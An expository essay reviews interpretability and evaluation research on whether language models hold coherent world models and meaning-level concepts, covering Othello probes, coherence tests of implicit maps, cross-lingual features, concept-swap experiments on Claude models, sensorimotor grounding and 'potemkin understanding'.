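*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that linear probes can read the board from the model when they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. The paper's baselines included a probe on a randomly initialized model, a kind of comparison that work on sparse autoencoders also turned out to need. The finding also made it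 simpler to edit the model's representation of the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that pushing the representation of an empty square in the "mine" direction is enough to change which moves the model predicts.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a single-layer model. A single layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, and the squares each player has used may already predict fairly well who owns a disc. Part of a probe's accuracy could therefore come from fairly simple statistics, which makes the edits better evidence than the accuracy.

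### World models that contradict themselves

A model can pass both tests without having a single coherent representation of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make a world model look sound when it isn't, and cites work that found the Othello model's board representation to be fragmented.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed a test that uses only the model's outputs. Let $q(h)$ be the true state of the world after a history $h$, such as the street corner a taxi has reached after a series of turns. Let $A(h)$ be the set of continuations that the model treats as possible. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should treat the same continuations as possible:

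$$q(h_1) = q(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; A(h_1) = A(h_2).$$

This is sequence compression. Its converse, sequence distinction, means that if two histories lead to different states, the model should recognize which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

On a square grid of streets, going one block north and then one east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. If a model predicts that a driver can continue north after the first route but not after the second, it can't be using one map for both. It might still get nearly every next turn right, because most trips follow common routes. Next-turn accuracy also doesn't distinguish between two corners that allow the same next turn but different later turns.

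Vafa and colleagues applied the test to maps, games and logic puzzles. Some models gave good directions for taxi rides even though the maps implied by those directions were incoherent, and these models became unreliable when a route needed a detour. In 2025, Vafa and other co-authors reported a similar result for planetary orbits. A transformer that predicted orbits well didn't apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to new physics tasks, and it seemed to have learned task-specific shortcuts.

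This limits what the Othello result can show. A model with an internal board can answer correctly in positions like those it was trained on, but that board may be a patchwork of local rules that agree with each other most of the time. The association view explains the failures on detours well, since a model that has learned common routes will fail when it has to leave them. It doesn't explain why editing one square of the internal board correctly changes which legal moves the model predicts. The best description is somewhere between learned associations and a fully consistent board.

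The test needs a world with known states and exact rules, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary text. It also needs a threshold for how probable a token must be to count as possible. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes this threshold because the results are sensitive to it, and checks models with adversarial sequences instead. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes more broadly that a model can predict the next step well without having grouped histories into the right states.

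The closest experiment on ordinary language is still a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues. They used short texts in which objects change, much like the story of Ana's key. They could read each object's current state from the activations of two pretrained models with linear probes, and editing those activations changed the text that followed in predictable ways. Jin and Rinard point out that Li's team fine-tuned models that others had already trained, which makes alternative explanations harder to rule out than in a model trained from scratch.

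### The same features in three languages

A representation of meaning should also stay the same when the text is translated. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced its answers with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the model's feed-forward layers using about 30 million features.

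The model represented the task and the word "small" with features that respond in many languages, and a separate set of features represented which language the answer should be in. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams, which keep the features that mattered most for the answer.

They then swapped each part of the computation separately:

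- Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the language features gave the original answer in a different language.

In the first swap, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the researchers used six times the original strength. As with Brinkmann and colleagues' grammar features, the effect may be larger than any that occurs in normal use.

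Three short prompts might not be representative, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. For example, if each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, particularly for English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

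Claude's shared features are still tied more closely to English than to other languages. For example, the features for large size connect more directly to the English words "big" and "large" than to words in other languages. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even in models trained without English or without a dominant language.

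Association easily explains why single words share features across languages. The web contains dictionaries and translated pages, and "petit" has much the same neighbours in French as "small" has in English. The swap from opposite to synonym is harder to explain this way. "Small", "little" and "large" all occur in similar contexts, so something besides similarity must determine which one is the answer. In Claude, a group of features seems to do this, and it works on words in other languages. "Opposite of" is also a pattern in text, so association could be extended to cover it, but the model would then be learning a relation between concepts that doesn't depend on particular words.

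Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their examples are the successes. The diagrams describe the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the swaps in the model itself are an important check.

### How neurons for a concept align during training

If shared features come from training, they should be missing at first. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", across training checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM. They took English sentences with and without each concept, machine-translated them into the model's other languages, and scored every feed-forward neuron on how well its activation separated sentences with the concept from those without it. For each concept in each language, the 500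 highest-scoring neurons are the "expert" neurons.

Before training, the first layer of the 560-million-parameter model contained the largest share of expert neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to the words themselves, which are all that an untrained model can use to recognize a concept. The overlap between languages grew during training and was greatest in the middle layers. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 expert neurons on average. Two random sets of 500 neurons from the roughly 100,000 in a model of this size would share less than 1%.

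The researchers also set the expert neurons to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. With neurons found from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model at step 10,000 wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000 it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons had apparently stopped carrying information about the language, so the model defaulted to the most common language in its training text. With neurons found from Swahili sentences, the model never produced Swahili text.

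This is some of the best evidence that training produces meaning-level features, since the same neurons come to respond to a topic in different languages. It is weaker evidence that those neurons track meaning rather than association, because a sentence about an earthquake also tends to mention magnitudes, damage and Japan. A neuron that responds to this whole cluster would also respond in different languages, and numbers and some names look the same in many of them. Shared spellings can't be the full explanation, though, because the neurons for Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam aligned closely despite their different scripts.

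All these experiments keep the content the same and change the wording. None compares sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A feature for a topic would be equally active on both.

### Swapping one concept and asking many questions

A concept should also be useful for more than one purpose. If a researcher changes a model's representation of France into one of China, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent should all change.

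Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test on recent Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, in many different contexts. They measured how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations, and averaged over a thousand texts:

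$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The direction for a token is its row in the unembedding multiplied by $J_\ell$. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, leaving a direction for something the model could talk about if a question required it.

The swap exchanges the strengths of two of these directions and changes nothing else. If an activation has strength 3 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", it has strength 1 along "spider" and 3 along "ant" after the swap. Claude answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which names neither animal. After the swap from spider to ant, it answered 6.

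Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, random swaps within a category produced the right new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps might work only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number.

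The test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. One swap at normal strength gave the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weakly present along its direction.

The association view can plausibly explain much of this apparently strong evidence for concepts. Word vectors computed only from counts can answer questions about capital cities. A direction that combines everything associated with China, together with a prompt that brings up words for capitals, could be enough to produce "Beijing". Arithmetic is harder to explain this way. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in the order the calculation requires, although none of these numbers is in the prompt.

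#### A concept the model uses for some tasks only

One experiment suggests that a model may not have a single representation of a concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence in the middle of a Spanish passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

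The model has at least two kinds of information about the language of a text, and the swap changes only one. If a concept is defined by its role, the direction for "Spanish" has much of the role we'd expect, but not all of it. People may be similar, since they can speak Spanish without thinking of the word "Spanish."

Some caution is necessary because Anthropic tested its own models, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in one token. The swaps also fail often. They failed in 30% to 46% of trials with an unstated middle step, and swaps at normal strength failed in 60% of trials in the test of many questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is far from a full replication.

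### What text leaves out about the senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the study. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or concrete they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each sense, and through actions with parts of the body such as the hand or foot.

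The models' ratings were most like people's on non-sensory qualities, less so on sensory ones, and least so on bodily action. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images, were closer to people on the visual ratings than GPT-3.5 and PaLM were, as we'd expect if the gap comes from missing experience. But they are also newer and differ in many other ways, so images may not be the only reason.

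Both views of meaning predict gaps like these, so the result doesn't decide between them. An explanation by association needs only the fact that people rarely write down which muscles they use to kick a ball. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) read the study as information about people, who learn concepts from both experience and language, two sources that are hard to separate.

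*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people.

Further training on human ratings can bring a model's sensory ratings closer to people's. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which fine-tuning on part of the Lancaster Norms substantially improved a model's ratings. The model may have learned only how to apply the rating scales to what it already knew, or it may also have learned new facts about words from the examples.

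Tests that give a model a few examples, like the one with colour words and coded colours, are better than tests that fine-tune it extensively. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a version of the colour test in 2022. They gave models a few examples linking words for colours or directions to positions in a coded space, then asked about related words. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could place several words for which it had been given no example. Jin and Rinard also cite an earlier finding that the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models resembles a map of how people perceive colour. Loose associations wouldn't be enough to produce this arrangement, but co-occurrence counts could be, as with the circle of months, because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways.

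### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that can explain a rhyme scheme often can't write a poem that follows it. People who can explain one usually can, so the paper argues that this failure undermines the use of human exams to test models.

They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts examples into valid and invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If the only common mistake about haiku is to think that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, then one question about the second line is enough to test a person. A set $S$ of questions with this property is a keystone. For every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

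$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does and still answer the keystone questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognize examples, write their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. When a model had defined a concept correctly, 40% of the examples it wrote and 40% of its edits were still wrong. It also got about 27% of yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an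 ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

This result fits the association view better than any other in this area. Many textbooks and websites repeat the definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme, so a model can learn to reproduce it without connecting it to the sounds of words. The models also failed on game theory, though rhymes may be a special case because tokens don't show the model how words are spelled or pronounced.

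The argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, but many economics students can define Pareto optimality and still get the exercise wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 23% of the examples it had to write, and Qwen2-VL on 62%. We can infer little about current models from these rates, though the method would work just as well on them.

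#### When the explanation and the method differ

A model can also explain its method wrongly even when its ability is correct and very general. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one route that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that finds that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned this explanation from how people describe addition, while gradient descent on the answers had produced the method it used.

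The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year. The volumes count up from a year ending in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. A memorized link between "Polymer, 36" and "1995" can't explain that change. The model applies one operation across very different wordings but describes that operation incorrectly, so the quality of its definitions is not a reliable guide to which features it has.
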